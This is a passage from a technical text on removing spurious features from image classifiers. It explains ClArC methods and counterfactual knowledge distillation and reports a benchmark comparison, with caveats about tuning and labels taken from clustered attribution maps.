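Labels for the spurious feature remove this guesswork. Suppose each training image has a label for whether a watermark is present ($q = 1$) or absent ($q = 0$). Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods, introduced in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, use these labels to find the direction in which the watermark moves the network's activations, then correct the network along that direction.

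Let $a$ be the vector of activations at some layer. One can train a linear classifier to separate marked from unmarked images and use its weights as the direction, but those weights can follow noise in the activations. This is the problem that Haufe and colleagues described for suppressor variables, and the remedy is again to use covariances:

$$v = \frac{\text{Cov}(a, q)}{\text{Var}(q)}.$$

Because $q$ is either 0 or 1, $v$ is the average activation of the marked images minus that of the unmarked ones. The images must all come from one class. If most marked images were horses and most unmarked ones were not, the difference would contain the horse as well as the mark.

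Projective ClArC removes the component along this direction. With $v$ scaled to length 1 and $\bar{a}$ as the average activation of the unmarked images, it replaces $a$ with

$$h(a) = a - v v^\top (a - \bar{a}).$$

Suppose a layer has two units, one for the shape of a horse and one for the mark. If unmarked horses average $(2, 0)$ and marked ones $(2, 3)$, the direction is $(0, 1)$, and the projection turns an activation of $(1, 3)$ into $(1, 0)$. The shape is unchanged because its direction is at right angles to the mark's. If the two directions overlapped, the projection would also remove part of the shape. The projection applies to every image of every class, so it also removes a feature that is spurious for one class but useful for another. A variant, Augmentative ClArC, instead shifts the activations of all images to the marked side and then retrains the later layers, since otherwise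 the network would assign every image to the class associated with the mark.

Right-Reason ClArC, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the activations alone and penalises the network's sensitivity to the direction. It minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \Big( \nabla_a \big[ m \cdot f(a) \big] \cdot v \Big)^2,$$

where $f(a)$ is the vector of class scores that the later layers compute from $a$, and $m$ contains one number per class. Setting an entry of $m$ to zero leaves that class uncorrected, and filling $m$ with random values of $1$ and $-1$ reportedly makes the penalty work better.

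The formula has the same form as the right-reasons term of Ross and colleagues, with a direction in place of a mask. Unlike a mask, a direction can represent a colour cast that covers the whole image, or a digit's colour separately from its shape. But the loophole in the gradient penalty remains, because the slope along $v$ can be zero at every training image and large between them.

### Counterfactual images and a teacher

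A counterfactual explanation is a version of an image, changed as little as possible, that the classifier assigns to a different class. If a network that should recognise smiles relies on how opaque a watermark is, an algorithm that alters a photograph of an unsmiling person until the network classifies it as smiling may make the watermark more opaque and leave the mouth unchanged. The altered photograph then exposes the shortcut, because anyone can see that the person still isn't smiling.

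Counterfactual knowledge distillation, introduced by Bender and colleagues in 2023, turns such images into training data:

1. Train a diffusion model on the original training images, so that it can produce realistic alterations.
2. Change each image, through the diffusion model, until the faulty network (the student) switches its prediction.
3. Show the altered image to a teacher, who can be a human expert or another network.
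4. If the teacher says that the image still belongs to its original class, add it to the training set with that label. Otherwise discard it.
5. Retrain the student on the enlarged set.

Realism matters in step 2 because an unrestricted search usually finds adversarial noise, which flips the prediction without revealing any feature a person would recognise. The algorithm therefore also follows the gradients of a smoother copy of the student. It produces several versions of each image and blocks the changes it has already used, so that each version alters a different feature.

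The images that step 4 keeps tend to fall in the rare groups, such as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, so the correlation in the training data weakens. The method can work even when the original data contain no such images. The outside information is the teacher's judgement of the right label for an altered image. The teacher doesn't need to know what the shortcut is or mark any region. Progress can also be measured without group labels, using the feedback accuracy, which is the share of altered images on which the teacher agrees that the class has changed.

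### A comparison with eight counterexamples per group

Delzer and Bender compared counterfactual distillation and two ClArC methods with two methods that use no explanations. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \mid \text{group } g\big].$$

In practice, group DRO updates on all groups and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. Deep Feature Reweighting keeps the network's features and retrains only its last layer, on a set with the same number of images from each group. It assumes that the network has already learned the right features but weights them badly.

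They used five image datasets with two classes each:

- Squares contains synthetic images where the class is the brightness of a small red square and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling contains faces with an added watermark whose opacity goes with the label.
- CelebA Blond uses a person's sex as the spurious feature for hair colour.
- Camelyon17 contains tissue samples with or without breast cancer, where the colour cast depends on the hospital.
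- Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose stage of growth goes with their size. The valid criterion is the number of cell layers.

The first four datasets each have two versions of 1,000 images, split into 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class lacks the spurious feature and 98% of the other has it, so each of the two rare groups has eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly and only the other is skewed, so there is one rare group. Follicles keeps its natural imbalance. It has 1,507 images, and the smallest group makes up about 8% of them.

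For every version, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and applied each method to that same network to try to repair it. The table shows average group accuracy, the mean of the test accuracies in the four groups. Group DRO, Deep Feature Reweighting and both ClArC methods had the true labels for the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Counterfactual distillation | Right-Reason ClArC | Projective ClArC | Group DRO | Deep Feature Reweighting |
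|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
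| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

Counterfactual distillation ranked first on six of the nine versions and second on two. It was the only method that clearly helped on CelebA Blond, where the spurious feature is a mixture of many cues. Its one failure was asymmetric Camelyon17, where average group accuracy did not change and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The altered tissue images looked plausible, but judging them takes a pathologist, and Delzer and Bender could not find out what was wrong with them.

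Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the nine versions, gives a slightly different ranking. It was 22.3% for the uncorrected networks, 35.8% for Deep Feature Reweighting, 47.9% for Projective ClArC, 48.4% for Group DRO, 60.5% for Right-Reason ClArC and 63.4% for counterfactual distillation. Projective ClArC, the simplest of the explanation-based methods, therefore no longer outperforms Group DRO on this measure.

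Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally did better, but this is not evidence for attribution maps. Counterfactual distillation uses altered images instead of maps, and the ClArC methods, given true labels, use a direction in the network's activations. Maps are used only when someone has to produce the labels.

### Labels from clustered maps

To test the case without known labels, Delzer and Bender used Spectral Relevance Analysis to group images by the similarity of their maps, then treated the clusters as labels for the spurious feature. This gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions. Over those five, group accuracy averaged 63.7% for the uncorrected networks and 85.0% for counterfactual distillation, which doesn't need such labels.

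| Source of the labels | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right-Reason ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 69.6 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| Clustered maps | 65.7 | 70.2 | 74.3 | 75.8 |

Right-Reason ClArC changed much more on some datasets than on average. With labels from clusters, it fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on symmetric Smiling, and from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, which is worse than no correction. On symmetric Squares it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%.

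The labels were almost perfect on Squares, where the spurious feature is simple. On symmetric Smiling, the clusters put 30 images into a rare group that has ten members, and only 20% of those 30 belonged there. The researchers could not get any reliable labels on CelebA Blond, where the maps often clustered by background colour. On Camelyon17, some maps clustered by a black bar that covers part of a few images and happened to appear in only one class. These clusters may reflect real shortcuts that nobody planted, which would make them useful for finding unknown faults, but they are useless to someone who needs labels for a particular feature.

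Producing the labels also took a lot of manual work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, probably because the groups differ so much in size, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. The choice of layer for the maps mattered most. An intermediate layer worked best for background brightness, and one of the last layers worked best for most other features. Maps that looked clear to a person did not reliably produce better clusters. Readable heatmaps often failed on CelebA, while poorer-looking ones succeeded on Squares. Success seemed to depend on whether maps resembled each other within a group and differed between groups.

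### Tuning on two images

The other obstacle was choosing settings for the ClArC methods, which require a layer, a way of computing the direction and, for the right-reason version, a penalty weight and a form of the loss. Delzer and Bender chose the settings with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images, where a rare group has two members. Getting one of those two images right or wrong moves the average by 12.5 points. A network that recognises only 30% of a rare group has a 9% chance of getting both images right, so a search over 100 such networks would find about nine with perfect validation accuracy on that group.

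Validation scores did not reliably identify the settings that worked best on the test images. For Projective ClArC on asymmetric Blond, correcting after the first convolutional layer worked best on the validation images, while correcting in the middle of the network worked best on the test images. On Follicles, the chosen version of Projective ClArC scored 76.6% on the test images, and a version that differed only in how it computed the direction would have scored 81.1%. When the labels came from clusters, choosing a Right-Reason ClArC network for Follicles by its validation score was about as good as choosing at random. Group DRO has fewer settings to search, which may be why its results were steadier.

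Counterfactual distillation avoided this problem because it had no large search. The researchers mostly used its default settings and chose how long to retrain by feedback accuracy. But their teacher was a network trained on balanced data, in which every group was equally common, so it had information about the rare groups that the competing methods lacked. In a real application, a human expert would have to judge the altered images, four for each original in this experiment, and might make more mistakes on unfamiliar ones. Anyone with a balanced training set could use the network trained on it directly, as with the balanced model in OSCAR.

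The set-up also held back the two methods that don't use explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting works best on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images, 32 in most cases, to give every method the same data. The networks usually classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, where Deep Feature Reweighting had 93 images from each group to retrain on, it reached 82.7%, within 1.2 points of counterfactual distillation and ahead of both ClArC methods. Delzer and Bender used Group DRO, normally a way to train from the start, to correct a network that had already memorised its rare examples. Each result comes from a single network design, and Bender is the first author of the paper that introduced counterfactual distillation.
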